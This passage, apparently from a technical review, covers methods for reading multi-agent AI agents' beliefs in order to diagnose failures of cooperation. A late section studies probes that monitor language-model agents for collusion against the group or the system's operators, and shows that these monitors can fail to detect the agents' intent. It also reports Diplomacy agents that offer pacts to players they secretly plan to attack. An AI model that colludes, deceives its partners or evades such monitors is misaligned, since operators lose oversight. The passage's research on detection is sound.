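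When a new agent was given access to the network's internal state, its average score with unfamiliar partners from the first group rose from 10.29 to 12.36. With the second group, the gain was smaller and less certain, from 17.49 to 18.30. Both scores are still well below what the agents achieve with copies of themselves.

The network estimates what a well-trained observer could infer from the play, but the player may have inferred less or something else. The estimate is therefore most useful as a standard to compare the player's behavior against. If the network predicts from a partner's hint that a card is playable and the player discards it, the hint contained the information and the player either missed it or didn't use it. A probe on the player's activations could help determine which.

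In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses a separate network to help choose its policy. In Overcooked, this network estimates a partner's intentions, such as "pick up an onion", and the agent uses the estimates to decide which known group of partners a stranger most resembles. It then switches to a policy trained for that group, which worked better than using a single policy trained for all partners. If such an agent fails with a stranger, an investigator can switch it to the right policy by hand, and if the team then succeeds, the agent had misjudged its partner.

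### Concepts without labels

All the built-in designs above require someone to name the facts in advance. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let the agents learn their own concepts. Each agent has a fixed number of slots, and the network computes the probability that each slot's concept is present. The agent must use these slots to choose its actions. During training, the slots must also contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent sees and, when combined with its teammates' slots, the state of the whole game. This pushes the slots towards describing the game without anyone specifying what each slot should represent.

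The agents did well in a foraging game and in StarCraft battles, winning more than 90% of the time on one of the hardest StarCraft maps. Their performance on that map dropped sharply with only eight slots. Using 24 slots made little difference on small maps but helped in complex battles.

The experimenters worked out afterwards what the slots meant. They measured how much a small change in each slot altered the reconstruction of each visible feature, such as an enemy's condition, and matched every feature to a slot. In one battle, the slot they had matched to a particular enemy became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack.

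These meanings are less certain than those of Grupen's facts. The matching procedure gives every feature a slot, even if none fits well. The features are also things the agent can see, so a slot matched to a teammate's health is not evidence of a belief about the teammate's plans. Because each agent's decision uses its teammates' slots as well as its own, part of what looks like a belief about a teammate may have come directly from that teammate. An investigator should treat a slot's name as a guess, and test it by overwriting the slot and checking whether behaviour changes in the way the name implies.

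### Choosing a readout

| | Probe on a finished agent | Named facts built in | Separate belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it diagnose an existing agent? | Yes, with access to its activations | No, the agent needs retraining | Yes, from recorded games |
| What does it estimate? | Information present in the activations | The estimates the agent acts on | What an observer could infer |
| What does it require? | Games with known answers | True facts throughout training | Many games in which the hidden facts are known |
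| Main weakness | The agent may not use the information | Extra information may bypass or hide in the facts | The agent may have inferred something else |

For an agent that has already failed, a probe is usually the first method to try, because retraining the agent with a bottleneck would produce a different agent that might not fail in the same way. For a new system, named facts are the better choice if the developer can list what the agent needs to know and the simulator can supply the true values. The investigator then knows what information reached the decision and can correct it. If the list is incomplete, an extra channel may preserve performance, but the investigator should also train probes on that channel to check whether it contains beliefs about the partner.

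Building a belief into an agent can also create information that a probe would otherwise not find. *SkyNet* (2026) studied a card game in which linear probes on an ordinary agent could not recover the total value of an opponent's hidden cards. When the network had extra outputs that encouraged it to track hidden information, probes on the best version explained about 17% of the variation in that total, which is still a weak readout.

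The developer also has to decide what the agent should predict about its partner. Most designs use the partner's next action or a future state of the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in some environments, predicting the agent's own future reward was more informative about the others' intentions. But this prediction is harder to use in a diagnosis, because a low expected reward could mean that the partner is hostile, incompetent or just slow.

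Tests of any of these readouts should include unfamiliar partners. A readout fitted only to an agent's usual team can score well by learning the team's habits, as the first probes in the landmark task did, and then fail in the games that need a diagnosis.

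## Comparing beliefs across a group

The readouts in the previous sections estimate one agent's beliefs at a time. But cooperation depends on how several agents' beliefs relate to each other, so an investigator who reads one agent's beliefs perfectly can still choose the wrong fix.

### Choosing which belief to correct

Suppose two agents face a stag hunt. If both hunt, each earns 4 points. An agent that hunts alone earns 0, and one that plays safe earns 3 whatever the other does. An agent that believes its partner will hunt with probability *p* expects 4*p* points from hunting, so it should hunt only if *p* is at least 0.75.

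Agent A is 80% sure that B will hunt, and B is 60% sure that A will. A expects 3.2 points from hunting, so it hunts. B expects only 2.4, so it plays safe. Neither agent has a belief-action gap, but A was too confident that B would hunt, and B was not confident enough that A would. The table shows what happens if an investigator tells one or both agents what the other did and then replays the game.

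| Belief corrected | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hunts | Plays safe | 0, 3 |
| B's | Hunts | Hunts | 4, 4 |
| A's | Plays safe | Plays safe | 3, 3 |
| Both | Plays safe | Hunts | 3, 0 |

The agents cooperate only if the investigator corrects B's belief and leaves A's unchanged. A's belief was further from the truth, with a total variation distance of 0.8 compared with 0.4 for B's, so an investigator who corrected the larger error first would end up with both agents playing safe. Correcting both beliefs at once reverses the agents' roles, because what each agent is told about the original game stops being true when the other reacts to its own correction. Before changing any belief, the investigator should therefore work out what every agent would do afterwards.

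In other games, who benefits depends on which agent's belief is corrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* discusses Chicken, in which two agents get 3 points each if both yield and nothing if both press on. If only one yields, it gets 2 points and the other gets 4. An agent should press on if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will yield. If both are that sure, they press on and get nothing. Correcting only one agent's belief makes that agent yield, so the other gets 4 points. An investigator who works for one agent's owner therefore has a reason to blame the other agent's belief.

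With more than two agents, cooperation also depends on how each agent thinks the others' choices are related. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a stag hunt for four language-model agents. An agent that hunts gets 10 points if all four hunt and 0 otherwise, while an agent that plays safe gets 3. An agent should therefore hunt if it is at least 30% sure that all three of the others will. Suppose it thinks each of them is 60% likely to hunt. If it thinks they decide independently, the probability that all three hunt is 0.6³, or about 22%, and it should play safe. If it expects them all to do the same thing, the probability is 60% and it should hunt. Asking the agent about each partner separately would not distinguish these cases.

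### Beliefs about beliefs

In the two-agent hunt, A misjudged how sure B was that A would hunt. If A knows the payoffs and expects B to respond sensibly to them, it knows that B will hunt only if B is at least 75% sure that A will. A's 80% estimate that B would hunt therefore implied an 80% chance that B was that sure, but B was only 60% sure. Asking A "Will your partner hunt?" would reveal the wrong prediction, but to find its source, the investigator would have to ask "How sure is your partner that you will hunt?"

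Agents can also fail because they reason about each other to the same depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents from Llama 3.3 70B with fixed depths of reasoning. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is level 0, predicts that partner's move and responds to it. A level-2 agent assumes its partner is level 1. Pairs of agents played 15 rounds in which each chose one of two options and both earned 5 points if their choices differed. They started on the same option and saw only their partner's previous choice.

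A level-1 agent scored the maximum of 75 with a level-0 or level-2 partner, but 0 with another level-1 agent. After each clash, each level-1 agent expected the other to switch, so neither did. Examining one of them alone would not explain the failure, because the same reasoning worked with other partners.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from how well each level has predicted the partner's moves. It scored at least 70 with every partner whose depth was fixed. Two copies of the agent scored 0 together when they always followed the level that had predicted best, but averaged 68 when they chose partly at random. The experimenters imposed these depths, so the results don't show that ordinary language models reason at a fixed level. Matching depths mattered less when the agents had a third option and produced more random answers.

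Models often struggle to separate what they know from what their partner knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. In one scenario, one copy was a tailor, the other was a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the prompts stated this to both players:

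| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | The word fits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | The word does not depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in the first two cases. When only one player knew the other's profession, the other models typically agreed on the expected word in 20% to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. They usually failed because the informed player didn't allow for its partner's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed almost every time unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. At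 least one player usually picked a word from its own profession, often after ignoring or inventing information about what its partner knew.

In many failed games, both players correctly described everyone's knowledge in their written reasoning but still chose different words. More information about their partner would not have helped those pairs. These findings come from only ten scenarios, and a language model classified the errors without a formal check against human judgements, so it is uncertain how often each type of error occurs.

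### The electronic mail game

Even perfect reasoners with correct beliefs can fail to coordinate. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed this with two players who exchange messages over an unreliable connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through an example with players called Lizzi and Joanna.

When there is an opportunity, which happens with probability 0.49, the players earn 2 points each if both take a risk, and a player who plays safe earns nothing. When there is no opportunity, which happens with probability 0.51, they earn 2 points each if both play safe. Anyone who takes the risk alone loses 4 points. A player who knows there is an opportunity should therefore take the risk only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too.

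Only Lizzi learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which sends a confirmation, which Lizzi's computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If there is no opportunity, Lizzi's computer sends nothing and she plays safe.
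2. If Joanna receives nothing, either there is no opportunity (probability 0.51) or the first message got lost (probability 0.49ε). The first explanation is much more likely, and Lizzi plays safe in that case, so Joanna should play safe.
3. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message and receives no confirmation. Either the message got lost (probability ε) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (probability (1 − ε)ε). The chance that her message got lost is ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half. If it did, Joanna received nothing and plays safe by step 2. Lizzi is therefore less than half sure that Joanna will take the risk, when she needs to be two-thirds sure, so she plays safe.
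4. Suppose Joanna's computer has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more. Her confirmation is more likely to have got lost than to have arrived, and if it got lost, Lizzi plays safe by step 3. Joanna should therefore play safe too.
5. The same argument applies after each further message, so both players always play safe.

After ten messages, both players know the opportunity exists, and each knows that the other knows. Each also correctly predicts that the other will play safe, and chooses the best response. An investigator would find no observation-belief gap and no belief-action gap, yet both players miss out on 2 points. They lack common knowledge of the opportunity, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each message adds only one more level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

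The problem can persist when the example is made more realistic. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing and more than two players. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) finds a similar obstacle in networks, where the distance between agents plays the role of the number of messages.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes how the players get their information. A mediator informs both in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message about the opportunity, and each message gets lost independently with probability ε. A player who receives hers is 1 − ε sure that the other did too. With the payoffs above, both players can sensibly take the risk when they receive a message, as long as ε is at most one-third. A single announcement to both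 agents may therefore achieve more than a long chain of confirmations.

The argument assumes that the players follow the chain of reasoning however long it gets, but language models may not. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies coordination between language-model agents, cautions that belief-based theories do not establish that the agents form the beliefs they describe. Two agents that stopped reasoning after a few confirmations might take the risk, and would usually do better for it. Before attributing a failure to missing common knowledge, an investigator should look for evidence that the agents worried about unconfirmed messages, and test whether a joint announcement changes what they do.

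### Deriving a team's beliefs from its behaviour

Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, built a system that compares beliefs across a team. They worked with simulated helicopter pilots that did not notice failures human observers quickly saw. In one run, a scout and two attackers were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the waypoint, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. No pilot reported a problem, so each assumed that the others were coordinating with it.

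The system starts from a library of the team's plans, which lists the conditions for starting and ending each one. Suppose the attacker with the faulty sensor is doing the monitoring:

1. It infers its teammate's plan from what the teammate does. The other attacker has landed, which fits the plan "wait at the waypoint".
2. It compares this with its own plan, "fly the route". The team is supposed to agree on its plan, so the difference signals a failure.
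3. It derives beliefs from the plans. An agent that is still following a plan presumably believes that none of the conditions for ending it hold, and one that has just started a plan presumably believes that the conditions for starting it do. The monitoring attacker therefore believes that it has not reached the waypoint, seen the enemy or received an order to halt. Its teammate must believe that they have reached the waypoint and that the scout has not yet called.
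4. It looks for contradictions among the beliefs that the team must share. Here the two attackers disagree about the waypoint, and the system reports this disagreement as the diagnosis.

The attacker can then adopt its teammate's belief and land, or discuss the disagreement with the other pilots.

Behaviour can fit more than one plan. A landed attacker may be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order to halt, and a flying scout may or may not have noticed the waypoint. Kaminka and Tambe tried two ways of choosing between interpretations: assuming as much agreement in the team as possible, and assuming as much disagreement as possible. They tested both on all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. The pilots followed different plans in six of these and the same plan in the other two.

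| Who monitors | Preferred reading | Failures detected, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker | Most disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |
| All three pilots | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |

When the attacker assumed disagreement, it raised the alarm in all eight cases, so its alarms were uninformative. When it assumed agreement, it missed the two failures in which both attackers followed one plan and the scout followed the other, because the scout would have flown ahead under either plan. The scout could see which plan the attackers were following, because attackers land under one plan and fly under the other.

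Kaminka and Tambe proved more generally that a team will detect every disagreement about its plan, without false alarms, if two conditions hold. The first is that for every pair of plans, at least one agent behaves visibly differently under the two. The second is that all team members watch those agents and assume as much agreement as possible. The proof assumes that the interpretations a monitor considers always include the correct plan, and it covers only teams whose members should all be following the same team plan.

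Explaining a failure was harder than detecting it. In another example, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but neither responded. The scout correctly detected a failure, but guessed that both had received an order to halt when they were still waiting for its message. Halting and waiting would both have conflicted with the scout's own plan, so the wrong guess didn't affect detection, but it led to the wrong diagnosis. In these experiments, the diagnosis failed whenever the inferred plan was wrong.

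The method also assumes that agents act on their beliefs. If an attacker had noticed the waypoint but flown on for some other reason, the system would have inferred that the attacker had missed it. The system therefore treats every belief-action gap as an observation-belief gap. Comparing beliefs also can't reveal the error if all three pilots miss the waypoint, because they then share the same false belief.

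Language models don't come with a library of plans and conditions, but an investigator can still compare their beliefs by using stated or decoded beliefs instead of inferred ones. The coding agents in *CooperBench* often had wrong expectations about their partners. For agents like these, an investigator could list what both must agree on, such as the default value of a shared option, and ask each agent about every item before the merge.

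### Many agents and long runs

The number of beliefs to compare grows quickly with the size of the group. In a game with seven players, there are 7 × 6 = 42 beliefs of one player about another, and 7 × 6 × 6 = 252 beliefs about what another player believes about someone. All of them can change every turn, so an investigator needs a way to choose which to read.

An investigator can measure how long a group takes to agree. Kaminka and Tambe did this for simulated football teams, using logs of each player's plan. They timed each disagreement from when any player in a subteam switched to a new plan until all the subteam's members agreed again. The defenders of their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 time steps to agree without communication and 6.8 with it. For the 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the game, the figures were 13.0 and 4.0. An investigator can use this measure to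 find the longest disagreements in a run and read the players' beliefs at those points.

Another option is to map which agents have reasons to cooperate. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory and benefit from temporary alliances. They simulated many continuations of a position and calculated the correlation between each pair of players' results. A strong positive correlation suggests that the two players can gain together, and a strong negative correlation suggests that they are rivals. In 30 test positions, the map matched human players' judgements of who was friendly or hostile better than a ranking by strength did.

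The map is based on the agents' policies and expected results, so it doesn't show what any agent believes, but it can be compared with those beliefs. If two agents' results are strongly correlated and one calls the other its main enemy, that belief is worth investigating.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for changes over whole training runs. They trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, to play the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. Two runs produced 6,400 game records, each about 50,000 tokens long. They ran a sample of these through a second language model, Gemma, and analysed Gemma's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to a recognizable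 concept, such as royal titles. The researchers then looked for features that became more or less common in the agent's output as training progressed.

One such feature showed that the agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which training rewarded slightly. The agent also began writing duplicate diary entries, which training did not reward. More messages between agents may therefore be a side effect of the reward rather than a sign that the agents are trying harder to cooperate.

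The features also gave early warning that one run was failing. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, but a classifier using 20 features could distinguish them starting around the sixth. Most of the signal came from a single feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game. The agent in the failing run had not learned to do this, a problem unrelated to its beliefs about other players. With only two runs, the experiment can't show how reliable such warnings are.

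The features helped people only some of the time. Thirty-two volunteers judged which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a description of something that had changed. One description, about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching to foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several passages contained no such switch.

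These features come from Gemma's activations as it processed the text, not from those of the model that was playing, so none of them is a decoded belief. A feature for dividing up the map can show that the agent proposes such deals more often, but not whether it expects its neighbours to keep them. Language-model summaries of the same games suggested a pattern more relevant to an investigator, in which the agent proposed pacts with powers it was secretly planning to attack. Describing this pattern to language-model judges did not significantly help them tell early passages from late ones, but the passages were only 250 tokens long, probably too short to include both the offer and the plan.

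These tools are therefore most useful for choosing which games and turns to examine. An investigator could use the features to find games in which an agent suddenly changed how it negotiated. They could then replay those turns and decode the beliefs from the playing model's own activations, or apply the group-level activation detectors discussed in the next section.

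## Checking what a readout really measures

Group-level detectors combine readings from several agents, so they can be no better than the probes that supply those readings. A probe can score almost perfectly without measuring what any agent believes or intends, and a November 2026 study found this problem in published probes.

Nobody has an independent record of an agent's beliefs, so the investigator trains the probe to predict the strategy the counterpart followed, which is known. The probe will use anything in the activations that helps, such as traces of a sentence in the prompt about the counterpart, the number of recent defections, or the result of the round if the agent has already seen it. Each of these can reveal the counterpart's strategy even if the agent has drawn no conclusion about it.

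Economists can give people a reason to report what they believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the payment and may not be motivated by it. But investigators can see all of a model's activations, change any of them, and repeat a question without the model remembering the first time.

### Four requirements for a belief

The first section listed Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough by itself.

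Accuracy is a fair test of a readout only on questions the model should get right. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with obvious questions, such as whether it is raining. For beliefs about a counterpart, the obvious questions come from games with overwhelming evidence, such as those where the counterpart has copied twenty varied moves in a row. A readout that fails on these games is unlikely to be useful on harder ones.

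However, an accurate probe may have learned something that merely coincides with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that detected true statements with more than 80% accuracy in a set of common facts that contained no negations. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated statements. Probes for an agent's beliefs about its counterpart can fail in the same way. If constant defectors are the only programs that defect often in the training games, a probe for "always defects" may detect only frequent defection. It will then mistake tit for tat for a constant defector during a run of mutual defection.

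Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it is hard to say what a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. This is much easier in a game with a short list of possible strategies, because Bayes' rule gives the justified belief.

Coherence means related readings fit together. Suppose an agent has just cooperated, and a probe reads its belief about its counterpart's strategy as 0.8 tit for tat and 0.2 always defect. The agent should then expect the counterpart to cooperate next with a probability of 0.8. If a second probe, trained to read the expected next move, gives 0.3, the two probes are not reading one consistent belief. This test doesn't require knowing the counterpart's real strategy. But passing it doesn't show that the probes read the agent's own belief, because many other things are also coherent, including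 what a typical observer of the game would believe.

Uniformity means the same readout works across subjects. A probe trained on prisoner's dilemmas should also recognize a reciprocating partner in a stag hunt or a series of trades. Herrmann and Levinstein report some evidence against uniformity, since the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They require uniformity mainly for the practical reason that we can't trust a readout on new questions without it. This matters for a diagnosis because the game in which cooperation failed is usually not one the probe was trained on.

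A model uses a representation if it relies on it when it acts. The next section covers experiments that test this by changing activations. A simple correlation between belief and action can be misleading. In the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's estimate of how likely its opponent was to play A was only weakly correlated with its own probability of playing A, with the correlation staying below 0.15. But the payoffs changed at random from game to game, so the same belief favoured A in some games and B in others, and even a perfect player would have shown a correlation near zero.

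Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong. They consider this redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value. The requirement is still worth testing separately in a diagnosis, because a readout that always matches the truth about the counterpart would never reveal a mistaken belief.

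### Comparing the probe with the raw history

A probe may identify the counterpart's strategy even if the agent has not inferred it, because the activations may store only the moves, from which the probe computes the strategy. To check this, an investigator can train the same kind of model directly on the moves and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

Sobotka and colleagues did this for Llama. They gave a linear predictor the payoffs, both players' earlier moves and the round number. For the task of identifying the opponent's type, they also gave it descriptions of the two possible types. The predictor was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action. But it was no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probe's accuracy was well above chance.

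To identify the opponent's type, one has to compare how often it plays A with two descriptions that change from game to game. A weighted sum of the inputs can't make that comparison, so the linear probe's success suggests that Llama made it. The probe's success on the opponent's strategy is weaker evidence of inference. How often the opponent plays A is close to a simple average of its moves, so the probe could nearly compute it from a stored record of them.

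The same comparison should work for tit for tat, which an agent can recognize only by comparing the counterpart's moves with its own previous ones. A linear predictor given only the separate moves can't make this comparison, because that requires multiplying them together. A linear probe on the activations can succeed if the model has already computed which moves match.

Simpler clues, such as how often each player has defected recently, may also reveal the strategy. An investigator should add these clues to the predictor, or compare only games in which both players defected equally often. If the probe still separates tit for tat from the other strategies, it must be using something other than the number of defections.

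Even an untrained network mixes its inputs in complicated ways, and some of these mixtures may happen to help a linear probe. Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the original probe's accuracy comes from such mixtures.

### Training the probe on random labels

A probe with thousands of weights may be flexible enough to learn almost any rule. Sobotka and colleagues cite control tasks, a method for detecting this that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In a control task, the experimenter replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones and trains the same probe again.

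The arbitrary labels must be assigned to something that recurs, or no probe could predict them in new games. For example, a counterpart's first five moves can follow 32 patterns. The investigator could randomly label half of these patterns X and half Y, then train the probe to predict the label. Suppose the probe identifies the real strategy in 85% of new games and the arbitrary label in 80%. The small difference would suggest that much of the probe's success comes from its ability to learn arbitrary rules. If it scored only 55% on the arbitrary labels, the 85% would be more convincing.

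Sobotka and colleagues used a related check called minimum description length, which measures how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. With two equally likely types, each label takes one bit without a probe. They sent the labels in blocks, and before each new block they trained a probe on the labels already sent. The better the probe predicted the next block, the fewer bits that block needed. A probe that needs many examples to become accurate does badly on this measure because the early blocks take many bits.

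Activations from the early layers did not reduce the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Activations from the best layer reduced it by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 32B and 1.20 for gpt-oss 20B. For Llama, 1,000 labels would need about 540 bits instead of 1,000. The opponent's type was therefore fairly easy to extract from the two larger models and much harder to extract from gpt-oss.

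Neither check would catch a probe that has learned the wrong thing if that thing is also easy to read. For example, a probe that tracks the number of defections might pass both checks.

### Rewording the prompt

A readout that measures a belief about the counterpart should give nearly the same answer when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues that decoded beliefs from models reading stories. The representation of what was really true stayed fairly stable when the wording changed, but the representation of what a character believed shifted, even with changes that should not have mattered.

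Sobotka and colleagues got more encouraging results in games. They swapped the action names A and B, replaced them with Z and Y, and moved the description of the opponent's type within the prompt. In poker, they also replaced the card numbers with letters. The accuracy of the decoded beliefs hardly changed. It also mostly held up when they presented the matrix games as a chief executive's business decisions, although the smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy.

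These results may be compatible, since a probe's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual readings change. A probe that chooses between two possible types and is right 75% of the time under each of two wordings could give different answers in up to half of the games. An investigator diagnosing a single failure should therefore reword that game's prompt several times and compare the readings. Training the probe on some wordings and testing it on others would also help, because a probe retrained for each wording may learn a different rule each time.

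### When the belief and the truth differ

A readout is most useful, and hardest to check, when an agent is wrong. In the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, such as the one about Noor the barista, both the truth and the character's belief were known. In a game, the agent is in Noor's position, but there is no record of its beliefs to check the readout against.

Misleading evidence can partly help distinguish a readout of an agent's belief from a readout of the truth. A program that moves at random will copy an agent's last six moves by luck about once in 64 times. If the agent initially considered tit for tat and random play equally likely, it should now put the probability of tit for tat at 64/65, or about 98%. The justified belief is then "tit for tat", although the true answer is "random". If the readout is "random", the true answer has probably leaked into the prompt.

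A readout may reflect the belief that the evidence justifies rather than the agent's own belief. For example, a probe could detect from the stored moves that the partner is copying the agent, even if the agent had missed it. To separate the two, the investigator needs an agent that reliably draws the wrong conclusion. They could create one by fine-tuning a copy of the model to expect defection from everyone, then checking its answers and choices to confirm that the fine-tuning worked. If the readout still showed strong confidence that the partner was playing tit for tat, it would probably be measuring the evidence rather than the agent's conclusion.

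Sobotka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining an internal belief as the most accurate estimate a linear readout can extract just before the agent acts. Critics could object that the agent may act on a different representation, which the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues answer that if the model has accurate information in a form it can readily use and still acts badly, it has failed to turn that information into a good action, whatever the mechanism. They add that comparing the agent's payoff with the payoff from the best response to the decoded belief doesn't depend on how the model represents the belief.

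Two agents could produce the same probe reading and the same defection for different reasons. One may have recognized that its counterpart was playing tit for tat but ignored that conclusion. The other may have stored the moves but wrongly concluded that its counterpart always defects. An investigator needs to tell these cases apart because only the second agent needs help interpreting the evidence.

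### Probes that detected an instruction

Probes for collusion show the problem most clearly. Agents collude when some of them secretly cooperate against the interests of the rest of the group or of whoever runs the system. These probes are meant to detect an intention rather than a belief about another agent, but they have the same measurement problem.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark with a core of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. Rose and colleagues trained probes on individual agents and combined the scores into one for the group. When they applied detectors trained on the committees unchanged to a card game, the best method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The detectors worked only partly in other environments, where agents had begun colluding without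 instruction. Rose and colleagues conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may miss some of what happens when collusion arises by itself.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that every colluding agent in the original data had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, even if it did not detect whether the agent intended to follow it.

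To separate the two, the experimenters generated 2,500 committee discussions with Qwen3-14B. Committees of three to eight agents talked for four rounds, then voted between a fair option and a target option. Some agents received a private instruction to steer the group towards the target. Others received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided not to go along, and these agents refused in private messages to their would-be partners. The experimenters tested each probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

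A probe trained by the original recipe couldn't distinguish colluding agents from those that refused (AUROC 0.46). A second published method, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal, did little better in Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had an honest reason to coordinate, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

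Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so the new probe might have been detecting the note instead. Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, then ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC dropped to 0.61. It fell less in a code-review task and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may be because the probe had not been trained on prompts without the instruction.

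In some groups, the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction. It was therefore often responding to what the agents had been told, regardless of what they did afterwards.

Timing can cause the same kind of error. In the committee data, a successful collusion was defined as one where every colluder voted for the target. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the target, without using activations, detected nothing before the vote but reached an AUROC of 0.990 after it. Language models that judged the discussions scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it. For the same reason, an investigator who wants to know why an agent defected should read its belief before the agent sees the result of the round.

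A simple model given only superficial details (message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size) separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.542, close to chance. Refusers were therefore a much better comparison group.

Comparisons between probes and text readers need similar care. The probe's advantage came largely from information the readers lacked. The probe used activations that reflected each agent's private instruction, while the readers saw only the public discussion. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. If a probe outperforms someone who reads the agents' messages, the investigator should check whether that person saw everything in the agents' prompts.

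### Evidence of the agent's own choice

Mohsin and Rahman also found some evidence that activations contain an agent's decision. They gave agents the collusion instruction followed by a sentence saying the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to distinguish clear cases of joining from refusals could not rely on the instruction, because both groups had received it.

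On new scenarios, this probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen joiner above a randomly chosen refuser 98% of the time. The experimenters then applied it to the original colluders and refusers with the instruction and private messages removed, and its AUROC was 0.73. The probe trained on instructed agents scored 0.61 on the same test.

The agents' own public messages remained in the prompt and may have differed, so the 0.73 is still not a pure measure of a hidden decision. The score also depends on how joining is defined, and it fell to 0.62 when the experimenters used a looser definition based only on votes. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly, which suggests it partly detected private agreement of any kind.

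Mohsin and Rahman also ran a test without any instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders and another on the replies of honest coordinators, then gave both the same honest prompt. The probe trained on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices did so with an AUROC of 0.928. The first probe can therefore respond to more than the text of an instruction. However, it may have picked up a trace of how the colluders' replies were written rather than the colluders' goal, and the test covered only ten scenarios.

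### Deciding what to compare

Mohsin and Rahman conclude from these results that a probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups in its training data. Its success can therefore be attributed to a single cause only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result of that cause. For each comparison in their study, they list what differs between the groups and what a high score could mean. For example, colluders and ordinary agents differ in their instructions, goals and decisions, so a high score could reflect any of the three.

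The table below adapts their method to beliefs about a counterpart.

| Comparison | What differs | What the probe may be reading |
|---|---|---|
| Games against tit for tat and against a constant defector | The moves and the belief | The number of defections, other patterns in the moves, or the belief |
| The same games, matched for how often each player defected | The order of the moves and the belief | Signs of copying, or the belief the agent formed from them |
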